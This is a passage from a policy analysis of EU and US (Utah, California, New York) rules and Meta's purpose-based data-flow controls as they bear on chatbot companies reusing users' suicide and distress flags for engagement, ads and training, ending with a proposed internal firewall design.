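### Replika and the problem of enforcement

No European regulator appears to have decided a case like this one. The closest action against a companion app is the case brought by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, against Luka, the US company that runs Replika. The Garante suspended the app in February 2023 over risks to minors, as PYMNTS reports, and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025.

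The Garante found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data, including developing its language model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. Luka also lacked effective age checks. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* reports that the regulator's reasoning included continuing risks to minors and vulnerable users.

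In *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, listed the provisions that Luka had infringed. The list includes the rules on lawfulness, transparency, data minimisation and data protection by design, but not Article 5(1)(b). The case therefore isn't evidence that Replika reused distress signals, and it didn't test whether a company may do so.

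The case is still relevant to the growth team because the Garante expected Luka to have a legal basis for each thing it did with people's data. The regulator also opened a second inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, which could cover the use of intimate conversations as training data. Luka has challenged the fine. The regulator held back formal publication of its order while that challenge was pending, according to Garante privacy's *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”*.

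Critics of the GDPR often say that its rules are strict but weakly enforced, and the Replika case gives them some support. The fine came more than two years after the suspension. It was €5 million, a quarter of the €20 million maximum for such infringements, and the maximum is higher for companies with a large turnover. Luka's failings were also easier to detect than a reused distress flag would be, since anyone can read a privacy policy or try to sign up as a child, but only a company's own staff can see an extra field in its notification model.

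Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the company to demonstrate that it complies, so a regulator that asks about the flag can demand documents rather than accept a denial. A company that processes health data on a large scale must also assess the risks in writing beforehand. Users can demand a copy of their data and be told what the company uses it for. They can also complain to a regulator or sue, and a single user can start a case, as Schrems did.

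All of these depend on somebody thinking to ask, and the woman in Lyon may not know that the flag exists. If she requests her data and the company's answer is incomplete, she is unlikely to notice. The threat of a fine probably restrains large companies with lawyers who read draft product plans more than it restrains a small companion app with no office in Europe.

### Changes under negotiation

Three sets of proposals could change the answer for the woman in Lyon. None was law by early December 2026.

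The Commission's Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. Its proposed Article 88c would let companies rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to develop and operate AI systems. A second change would create an exception for special-category data that appears incidentally in AI training. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported both. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to wider exceptions for one technology in a law meant to be technology-neutral.

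The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. It kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and a version of the AI provision. The campaign group noyb, founded by Schrems, reads this version as making almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful (*AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*). It argues that the safeguards the Council mentions, such as the right to object, would apply anyway. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

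A model that times notifications is an AI system, so the growth team would cite the new provision. But even on noyb's reading, legitimate interest would give the team only an ordinary legal basis. The flag would still be health data, so the team would also need an exception under Article 9. The proposed exception for incidental data doesn't fit a flag that the company created on purpose. It fits much better when a company trains a chat model on millions of conversations, some of which happen to mention suicide. The amendments would therefore do more to allow that kind of training than to allow reuse of the flag.

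The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 12 would extend the DSA's advertising bans to traders in general, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The bans would then cover chatbots that aren't platforms, but again only for ads. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves that ban out.

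Two less prominent provisions may matter more to the growth team. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to manipulate consumers. Article 5(3) would redefine vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A suicidal crisis fits that definition far better than it fits the AI Act's list, and the crisis doesn't have to be long-term. The wording comes from the current directive's rules on aggressive practices, which already count knowingly exploiting such a misfortune against a trader, and a stored flag would be good evidence that the company knew.

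The proposal would also address weak enforcement by letting the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reported, impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Users could switch off some addictive features, but Domínguez de Olazábal objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Relying on users in this way is a particular problem when they are in a crisis.

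The proposed KIDS Act comes closest to a rule about distress flags. Article 14 would bar companion chatbots, and general chatbots that minors can use, from having features likely to create emotional dependency. According to Roeingh, it would also stop them by default from carrying information or analysis from a minor's earlier conversations into later ones, except where safety requires it. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act as the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in operative provisions.

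"Analysis" seems broad enough to include a crisis flag. If the woman in Lyon were 15, the chatbot could use the fact that she was suicidal on Tuesday to respond more carefully on Wednesday, but not to seem like a closer friend. However, the article limits what happens inside conversations, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover a notification sent before one starts. Roeingh points out that the article also doesn't expressly address training, and its protection would end at 18.

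## Utah, California and New York: statutes on what chatbots may do with disclosures

Three US states have enacted limits on what a company may do with what people tell a chatbot, while Europe's proposed rules for companion chatbots are still drafts. Utah's 2025 law covers mental health chatbots. California and New York followed in 2026 with laws that mainly protect users under 18. Each law prohibits some ways of reusing a distress signal and permits others, often because of a few words in the text.

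### Utah: no selling and little advertising

Utah's HB 452, codified as *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), applies to chatbots whose conversations resemble the confidential ones people have with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also claim, or a reasonable person must believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. Ash, a mental health chatbot, clearly meets both conditions. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, but many people use it this way, so whether the law covers it is arguable.

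A supplier may not sell a Utah user's health information, or anything the user types, to a third party or share it with one. The law makes exceptions for a health care provider if the user consents, for the user's own health plan if the user asks, and for contractors the chatbot needs to work. It makes no exception for advertisers, even with consent, so a therapy chatbot in Utah couldn't share client lists with them as BetterHelp did. The law defines health information as any information relating to a person's physical or mental health, so the ban covers a stored vulnerability flag as well as the messages it was based on.

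The advertising rules also restrict what the supplier does internally. It may not use what someone types to decide whether to show them an ad, to pick the product or to customize the ad's presentation. The rules seem to cover crisis flags too, since the supplier had to use the messages to produce the flag, though a supplier might object that the flag is its own inference and not something the user typed.

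The one exception is that a supplier may use someone's messages to decide whether to show an ad for the chatbot itself. If a man writes that he can't face the weekend alone, the supplier may choose that moment to offer him its premium plan, but it still may not tailor the offer to his loneliness. A notification urging him to come back might count as an ad for the chatbot, in which case the supplier could use his messages to decide whether to send it. If the notification isn't an ad, the law doesn't restrict it.

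Read literally, the advertising ban also stops a supplier from using a conversation to *withhold* an ad, because that too is a decision about whether to show one. OpenAI's placement rules for ChatGPT depend on this kind of decision. A mental health chatbot in Utah would have to leave out other companies' ads entirely or show them regardless of what the user is saying. Leaving them out is the better choice, and it means no distress signal has to reach an ad system. Utah seems very unlikely to punish a company for withholding an ad from a suicidal user, but the text doesn't protect a company that does so.

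Utah's law does not stop a supplier from using messages or flags to train models, run product experiments or increase retention, as long as the supplier does not share the data with others. The state's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

### California: a limit on every use

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives the operator of a companion chatbot three options: keep children out, check users' ages and protect those under 18, or give everyone the protections meant for children.

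Section 21813 contains the data rule. An operator may not use or share personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot beyond what is necessary for one of three purposes:

- to "provide or maintain a product or service requested by the child user"
- to protect users' safety, security or the integrity of the service
- to comply with the law or defend legal claims

This US statute imposes purpose limitation, and it is simpler than the European version in one respect because it covers all personal information from the chatbot. Nobody has to establish that a flag is health data or that a new use is incompatible with an old one. The statute also covers proxies for distress, so an operator whose ranking model uses what time a girl writes and how long her messages are needs a permitted purpose for that too, even if no one has labelled her as distressed.

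It is hard to say whether retention features count as providing the service. A girl who asks the app to message her at seven each evening has requested that message, but if she only opened an account to talk to a character, she requested conversations, which the app can hold without predicting when she is most likely to respond to a notification. A companion company could answer that it sells an ongoing relationship in which the character sometimes writes first. Even if a court accepted that, the company would have to show that it needs to know she was suicidal to send the message. "Necessary" is a demanding standard, and using a crisis flag to time notifications should fail it.

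Other parts of the law make such messages less likely. For children, push notifications are off by default, and only a parent can turn them on. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Several of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would probably conflict with these rules.

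It is less clear what training the rule allows. An operator may use a child's messages to improve a crisis classifier, because that protects users' safety. Training a reward model to keep children talking doesn't fit any of the three purposes. Training a general chat model falls between these cases, since a company could argue that it has to keep doing so to "maintain" the service. The rule may not cover de-identified conversations at all, because it takes its definition of personal information from California's privacy statute, which excludes de-identified data. Crisis Text Line supplied Loris with that kind of data.

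The advertising rules also leave a gap. An operator may not target a child with ads based on personal information in the chat, but it may show age-appropriate ads based on an interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session. A boy who asks what to buy to help him sleep has expressed such an interest, even if he can't sleep because he is in despair.

### Memory with a safety exception

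By default, operators must turn off "persistent conversational memory", meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones. The definition excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". An operator could therefore keep a note like OpenAI's safety summaries to respond more carefully a few days later, but couldn't use it to make a character seem like a closer friend unless a parent had turned memory on.

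The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can reopen old conversations if the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to allow memory by default at this age if the operator has effective controls, such as stopping the chatbot from recalling or extending conversations on high-risk topics. To apply such a control, the operator needs a distress signal that identifies which old conversations touched on those topics.

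### What California makes companies keep

If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or do both. Notifying the parent is not an option if it would put the child at risk of serious harm.

An operator that notifies a parent under this rule must keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, and may not delete the child's account during that time. The same applies if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. These records could be vital evidence for a bereaved family, but they are also among the most sensitive the company holds, and the law sets no limit on how long it may keep them.

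Anyone who is at least 15 when the three years begin will be an adult when they end. The data rule protects the personal information of "a child user", and the law doesn't specify whether that protection continues after the user turns 18. The better reading is that it does, because the company collected the information from a child. But a company could argue otherwise, and if it succeeded, a crisis record from age 17 would lose its main protection while the company still had to keep it.

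### Audits and penalties

Adam's Law requires independent child safety audits, which must cover the operator's controls for complying with the data rule. An operator must have its first audit by 1 January 2029 or before it first releases a companion chatbot, whichever is later, and another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a major change that its risk assessment links to greater risk for children.

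The auditor gets access to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, though the operator may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the operator's premises. Documents can show that a company has a rule against giving crisis flags to its growth team, but not necessarily that its systems follow the rule. The public sees only a high-level summary of the audit report. California's attorney general receives a more detailed summary and can demand the full report for cause.

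The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Only the version that applies if AB 1405 does not take effect by then includes its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

Companies with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year don't need an audit until 2032. This probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, including some that pressed users hardest to stay, but not large companies that already have privacy teams. The data rule still applies to the exempt companies from July 2027, but no outside auditor has to check whether they follow it for the first four and a half years.

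Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company deliberately used the crisis flags of 10,000 children to time notifications, the maximum penalty would be $150 million, the same amount Twitter paid over the contact details of more than 140 million people.

Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue, but only over certain parts of the law, including the crisis protocol, the default settings and the list of behaviours that operators must try to prevent. That list includes in-chat advertising that breaks section 21813, so a family could sue over an unlawful ad. The data rule isn't among the parts they can sue over, so if the company had secretly put a flag into a retention model, the family would usually have to rely on a prosecutor.

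### New York: one session or twelve hours

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 2027 instead, and warns that an approval memo attached to the bill may change the date.

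The law covers almost any conversational generative AI system, except tools limited to purposes such as customer service. It bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors and for anyone else, including adults, whose age the company hasn't checked.

One category is the use of information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user shared in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" such information. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the law restricts using the information, not storing it, and doesn't define a session.

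The clause also applies only to design features that use the information during an interaction between the user and the chatbot. A model that decides whether to send a notification while the user is away may be working outside any interaction, and a team that trains a reward model on last month's chats is working outside one. The clause permits the use of anything the user said within the current session in the last twelve hours. If a girl writes that she hates her body, an ad system could apparently show her a diet product immediately, because the law has no separate rule on advertising.

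Another banned category is outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". A reply that talks a suicidal teenager out of phoning a helpline so that the chat continues would clearly violate this ban. But the standard refers to the chatbot's own guardrails, so it prohibits less when a company's guardrails are weak.

The same New York law allows companies to use information collected to determine someone's age only for that purpose. They must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it. The law sets no similar limit on the use of signs of distress, though lawmakers could have included one with an exception for safety.

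### Testing the New York rule on a crisis

Suppose a 16-year-old in Buffalo tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been saving up pills. On Thursday she opens a new chat and asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. OpenAI designed its safety summaries for cases like this.

California's safety exception lets the chatbot use what she said on Monday. New York's law has no such exception, so read literally, it forbids this use. The same problem arises outside mental health. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a sweet containing peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using the earlier remark to warn the child.

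A company could try to justify using Monday's messages under New York's 2025 law on AI companions, which the new law expressly leaves in place. The 2025 law, listed in AGORA as *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, requires a protocol that includes detecting expressions of suicidal ideation and referring the user to crisis services. But a company can comply with both laws by scanning only the current conversation, so the 2025 law doesn't clearly authorise using earlier messages.

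Changes to the bill made the company's case a little harder. As introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) listed the use of old health information as one way of simulating companionship, so a company could have argued that a safety note doesn't simulate companionship. The final text makes the use of old information a separate category, which removes most of that argument.

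The risk of a lawsuit over a helpline message is probably small. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and her office helped write the bill. The office could publish guidance saying that it won't pursue genuine safety uses. Without that guidance, a cautious company facing penalties of up to $25,000 per violation might switch off detection across conversations for minors in New York, who are among the people the detection is meant to protect.

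Companies can work around the problem by acting on a crisis while it is happening, for example by alerting a parent. They could also let parents turn on a more careful mode, because the clause covers only information acquired from the user. Neither option would help a child whose parents don't know she has an account.

New York's attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data" and any algorithm trained on it, much like the FTC's remedy in the Everalbum case. That wording is a poor fit for the reuse of distress signals, because the company obtains the girl's message lawfully and breaks the law only by using it later. A court might still order destruction under its power to grant other relief, but the wording doesn't guarantee it. The January version would also have let injured users sue for damages, including punitive damages, but the legislature removed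 that right.

### Four uses of one flag

The table shows how the three laws apply to a crisis flag that a company has stored. The California and New York columns assume that the user is under 18.

| Use of the flag | Utah (mental health chatbots) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline | Allows it | Allows it, including in later conversations | Allows it in the same session for up to twelve hours; appears to bar it after that |
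| Choosing an ad | Bars it, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself | Bars it, though ads may reflect an interest in products that the child expresses in the session | Bars it in a chat if the information is old; otherwise has no rule |
| Timing a notification | Has no rule, unless the notification counts as an ad | Probably bars it unless the message is for safety; push notifications are off by default | Probably has no rule |
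| Training a model | Allows it inside the company | Allows it for safety; probably bars it for engagement | Has no rule |

Utah's ban on selling and sharing is broad, but California's law is the only one of the three that clearly limits how a company uses a flag internally, beyond advertising and the conversation itself. It is also the only one that separates safety from other purposes, so it can be strict about notifications and still allow a chatbot to remember a crisis. Adults get much less protection. California still requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users of any age, but its data rule doesn't protect adults whose age the company has checked.

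### Other states and Congress

In their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By August they listed enacted laws from 15 states, including a Maine law that only requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human. The tracker's categories include harm detection, engagement optimization, training, advertising and data sharing, but none covers the reuse of what harm detection finds, probably because so few bills deal with it directly.

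Three federal bills had also advanced by then. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the European proposal of the same name. Senate committees had approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, sponsored by Ed Markey, and the CHATBOT Act, sponsored by Ted Cruz. According to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), the CHATBOT Act would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and push notifications. Those controls resemble California's default settings, except that California starts with notifications off. In late October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

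### Do detection mandates create the danger?

One objection to these laws is that they cause part of the problem they are meant to solve, because companies ordered to detect suicidal users must infer something very private about everyone they scan. Hanson gives the example of Oregon, whose law covers signs of an "intent" to self-harm, so a company has to interpret indirect clues as well as plain statements. Washington and Connecticut have privacy laws that protect inferred health data, including conclusions about someone's mental state.

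The objection that a mandate leads to more inference is correct, but a company can infer something without storing it. A classifier can score a message, trigger a helpline banner and discard the score, and the company can add one to a daily total for its report to the state. The message itself usually stays in the chat history whether or not anyone scans it. A stored flag makes that message quick to find among millions, but most detection mandates don't require companies to store a flag.

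California's three-year preservation duty is harder to defend on these grounds because it does require storage. But it applies only to a small group of serious cases, and the data rule restricts what the company may do with the records. Lawmakers could reduce the danger further by setting a deletion date and requiring companies to store the records separately from their product systems.

Detection mandates give companies a reason to infer that someone is suicidal. The health privacy laws that Hanson describes as conflicting with these mandates can usefully limit what happens to that inference afterwards. They can also cover adults, whom California's data rule mostly leaves out. Companies would still benefit from clear permission to use the inference for safety, since without it they face the same uncertainty as in Europe and New York.

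### The cost of fifty different rules

The other common objection is that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies without making children safer. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes this argument about the nearly 100 state bills. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked Hochul to veto New York's bill partly because it would add requirements that conflict with the state's 2025 law. CCIA also called the bill's terms too vague to follow, although some of the phrases it quoted come from the January version. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who does not oppose regulation as a trade group might, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined.

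The three laws conflict less on the reuse of distress signals than this suggests. A company that used the signals only to protect people would already meet most of the laws' requirements on ads, notifications and training. It could follow that rule nationwide and wouldn't need a different notification model for each state.

Differences between state laws cause harm when one state forbids what another sensibly allows. If a company builds one product for the whole country and follows New York's memory clause, a teenager in California loses protection that California's law was written to permit. A federal law could fix this, but so could a short amendment in New York that copied California's exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

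## Building an internal firewall: Meta's system for tracking data by purpose

A law against reusing crisis flags works only if the company can control where data goes inside its own systems. In 2021, Facebook engineers warned in a memo that their company couldn't. The memo leaked, and Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022) reported on it in *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*. The engineers wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it couldn't confidently make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose" (quoted in Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data*).

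Computing's *Facebook has no idea what most of its user data is used* describes a memo from Facebook's Ad and Business Product team. In it, engineers blamed systems built with "open borders". They compared the mixture of user data to ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. The memo described a plan to send tens of thousands of uncontrolled data inputs through a single choke point, where the data would get a label governing its use. Meta replied that the memo didn't describe its extensive privacy controls and so didn't show that the company was breaking the law.

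At a hearing in March 2022, a court-appointed expert asked two senior Facebook engineers what personal data some 55 internal systems held. The Intercept (2022) reported that the engineers struggled to answer. The expert also asked how to find out which systems held data that machines had inferred about users. "I don't know," replied Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director. A crisis flag is this kind of inferred data. Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data* quoted Meta's response that no single engineer could be expected to know where every piece of information is.

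### Permission by purpose

Ordinary access control determines who may open a file. Purpose-based access control, which predates Meta's system, also checks why they want to open it. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun and Li attach intended purposes to each piece of data and compare them with the purpose of each request.

The purposes form a tree, in which a general purpose such as marketing branches into specific ones such as marketing by email. If $A$ is the set of allowed purposes for some data and $B$ is the set of prohibited ones, the company may use the data for

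$$A^{\downarrow} \setminus B^{\updownarrow}.$$

The single arrow adds every purpose below those in $A$, and the double arrow adds every purpose above or below those in $B$, so prohibitions take precedence in any conflict.

Suppose a company allows crisis flags to be used for "safety", a category that includes showing a helpline and human review. If a manager later adds "winning back distressed users" to that category, the system will allow that use too. A careful company would list the specific uses it allows instead of the whole category.

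Byun and Li wrote that they were "not concerned with information flow issues". Their system checks the request to read a flag, but not whether the reader then copies it into a table that anyone can open. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) points out that such systems also usually treat a person's role as their purpose, so they offer little protection against someone who gives a false purpose.

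### How Policy Zones works

Meta's later solution is Privacy Aware Infrastructure, a set of tools that includes a system called Policy Zones. Meta (2024) explains that it had relied on checks written into its code at particular points and on lists of who could open each dataset. As privacy rules spread across dozens of systems, engineers couldn't keep auditing every place where one dataset fed another. Policy Zones uses information-flow control, which restricts where data can go after a program has read it.

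*A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (2026) argues that privacy requires controls on both where data flows and why it is used. Flow tracking alone can't distinguish a good reason for using data from a bad one, and an authorised reader can still leak data after passing a purpose check. Policy Zones combines both controls.

Meta illustrates the system with a made-up rule that it may use banana data for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread:

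1. Engineers put a label on the banana database.
2. Any program that reads the database must carry the same label, which creates a "zone" around it.
3. When the program tries to write data somewhere, the system checks whether the destination has the label too.
4. At first the system only logs violations. Engineers resolve each one by labelling the destination, cutting off the flow, or recording that no banana data really passes through it.
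5. They then turn on enforcement, and the system blocks new violations as they happen.

In July 2025, Meta (2025) described how this works in its data warehouse, where millions of jobs a day compute new tables from existing ones. In simplified form, a job that combines tables 1 to $k$ has to meet two conditions:

$$L_{\text{new}} \supseteq L_1 \cup \dots \cup L_k, \qquad q \in P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_k.$$

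$L_i$ is the set of labels on table $i$, $P_i$ is the set of purposes those labels allow, and $q$ is the purpose of the job. The new table inherits every label from its source tables, and the job can run only if every source table allows its purpose. If one of ten source tables contains crisis flags, the new table is at least as restricted as the flags. Meta also controls who can create a label, attach it to a dataset or remove it.

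Trained models also inherit labels. Meta gives the example of a spam filter trained on information about messages, such as when they were delivered. The training job takes on the messaging label from its data and passes it to the finished model. A crisis classifier would be similar, since it is also a safety tool trained on private communication.

Meta needs data lineage, a map of how data moves through its systems, to know where labels belong. Meta (2025) explained its method that January using religious views, which people can enter in Facebook Dating to find matches but which Meta says it won't use to personalize its other products. The company analyses its code and compares samples of what enters and leaves a program. If "Buddhist" goes in and "Buddhist" comes out, the flow is obvious. If a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out, the comparison finds no match, and a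 human reviewer has to work out what happened. The comparison could miss a crisis flag in the same way, for instance if the flag became a count of the helpline banners someone has seen. Jha and Aydin (2026) report in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* that the lineage map had billions of links by June 2026.

Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how the company extended this tracking to generative AI. When someone talks to Meta AI through the company's smart glasses, Meta tracks the data through its web servers, logs, data warehouse, language model calls and any training jobs that use it. A training job may start only if the rules allow all of its data to be used for the job's purpose.

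All of this depends on labelling the right data. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which might hold a person's age or how long a computer should keep a temporary copy of a file. Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the rest. Meta warns that a classifier can look accurate while missing most of a rare sensitive category. Crisis flags would be rare, but a company can label them when it creates them. It would have more trouble finding old copies of those flags, or notes about a crisis in a chatbot's memory.

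### Limits of Meta's account

These descriptions all come from Meta. They give the scale of the system, but not how many forbidden flows it misses or how often staff approve exceptions. In July 2025, some warehouse jobs still used general programming languages that Policy Zones couldn't fully follow, so Meta kept that processing separate. The 2021 memo expressed doubt that labels travelling with the data would be enough to satisfy regulators, and outsiders can't tell whether Policy Zones has proved that doubt wrong.

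The system also enforces only the purposes Meta chooses. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads, so Policy Zones could work perfectly and still let those conversations reach the ad system. The published examples cover messaging data, religious views and AI glasses, but not signs of distress.

### A firewall for crisis flags

An internal firewall is a set of technical and organisational barriers that stop data held by one part of a company from reaching another. Using Meta's technique, an invented companion app could build one around its crisis flags like this:

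| Part of the design | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Separate storage | Keeps flags in their own database, under random identifiers that only the safety team's software can link to accounts |
| Purpose label | Allows four uses: showing a helpline, taking extra care in later chats, human review, and training and testing the crisis classifier |
| Permitted readers | Gives access to one program for each use and to a few trained reviewers |
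| Inheritance | Puts the same label on anything computed from a flag, including counts and models |
| Expiry | Deletes flags and the tables computed from them after 30 days |
| Exclusions | Keeps labelled data out of experiment dashboards and out of training sets for everything except the classifier |
| Separate staff | Has the safety team report to someone other than the head of growth, and doesn't tie its pay to usage |
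| Named owner | Makes one person approve every new reader and every removal of the label |

Thirty days is an arbitrary limit, but it leaves time for follow-up conversations and stops false flags from piling up for years. Some cases would need exceptions. A sealed archive that no product software can read could satisfy California's requirement to preserve certain crisis records for three years. An app that withheld ads from distressed users would have to give its ad system some signal, which would raise the problems already described for ChatGPT.

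The company might want to remove flagged conversations before it trains a chat model on user ratings, but the ban on training would block the job. Because the flags determine which conversations remain, the training set is computed from the flags, and the inheritance rule would apply the label to all of it. The owner should be able to approve the release of this training set, provided that the training team doesn't get a list of what the safety team removed.

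### Following one flag

A man tells a chatbot that his family would be better off without him. A classifier flags the message, the app shows him a helpline, and the safety team's software stores the flag. The message itself stays in his ordinary chat history.

On Monday he starts a new chat. The chat software checks whether to take extra care and receives only a yes, without the score or the original message. It then adds an instruction to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its reply. This complicates the labelling, because a language model blends everything in its context, so each reply may now partly depend on the flag. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how labels can spread until every piece of data has all of them, which makes them useless. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues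 (2026) simulated systems of AI agents and found that better design reduces this spread but can't fully prevent it. They conclude that such systems also need ways to remove labels.

The companion app should probably keep the label on Monday's conversation. The man can still read and continue the conversation. The company can no longer use it for engagement training or notifications, but the firewall is meant to prevent those uses.

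On Wednesday, an analyst on the notification team writes a query that combines the flags with a log of when people open messages, to find the best hour to contact flagged users. The query is part of a job whose registered purpose is timing notifications. The flags can't be used for that purpose, so the system stops the query before it reads any data and shows her the owner's name.

She then tries a table of helpline banners that another team uses to find display errors. The table inherited the label, so the system blocks her again. Next she registers the query as safety research. A system that checked only the purpose might allow this, but the query writes its results to the notification team's table, which doesn't have the label. Only the owner can add it, so the system blocks the transfer.

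On Thursday she stops trying to use the flags and instead feeds the notification model the time and length of each user's messages. Nothing blocks this, because none of the data came from a flag. After 30 days the app deletes the man's flag, which doesn't change the notification model.

### Three strengths of separation

A company that says it keeps distress signals away from its engagement systems could mean any of three things:

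| Strength | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flag separation | The system doesn't read the flag | The system may read a copy, or a count or list made from flags |
| Lineage separation | The system also reads nothing derived from the flag | The system may infer distress from other data |
| Outcome separation | The system doesn't treat distressed users in ways that raise their engagement | The company needs some way to identify distressed users in order to check |

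An access list can provide flag separation, and a system like Policy Zones can come close to lineage separation, but neither deals with proxies. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 users, 1,500 of them at risk, suppose that 40% of the at-risk users write long messages after 2 a.m., compared with 2% of everyone else. Of the 20,570 people who write these messages, 600, or 2.9%, are at risk, which is about 19 times the average rate. A crisis flag is a stronger clue, at about 80 times the average, but the late-night messages are still informative enough to exploit, and they have no label.

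Flag and lineage separation also don't change a model's trained weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Some models in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned from conversations alone to single out vulnerable users. Such a model wouldn't inherit a label, because its training data contained no flags. Blocking an older model from reading flags wouldn't remove what it had already learned from them.

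Outcome separation covers both problems because it concerns what happens to users. One way to define it is to compare the product with a version that has personalization turned off. If $Y_1$ is a user's engagement with personalization and $Y_0$ is their engagement without it, the standard is

$$E[\,Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{distressed}\,] \le 0.$$

Ordinary improvements, such as faster replies, are present in both versions, so they don't affect the comparison. The standard is strict, since some personalization may both help distressed people and lead them to use the app more. It also misses manipulation aimed at everyone, such as when some companion apps cling to users who say goodbye, so a company would also need to measure harm directly.

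In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and Ko (2017) propose looking inside the model instead. They define proxy use as an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with protected information and likely to affect the output. Their method finds such calculations and alters the model to remove any that are separately judged inappropriate. In the analyst's notification model, it might find a step that combines late hours with long messages. A large language model is much harder to break down into steps that a person could judge this way.

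### What separation costs

Safety teams need product data. If crisis flags double in a week, they may need to know that a new character appeared on Monday or that the app began sending messages at midnight. The firewall lets them use this data because data can move from a less restricted store to a more restricted one, but it is harder to let results back out.

Product teams need some of those results, because averages hide what happens to small groups. Suppose that 10% of the 1,500 people at risk have a further crisis in a given week, and a redesign raises this to 15%, which is 75 more people. But across all 1,000,000 users, the rate rises only from 0.015% to 0.0225%, and a team that sees only averages would be very unlikely to notice.

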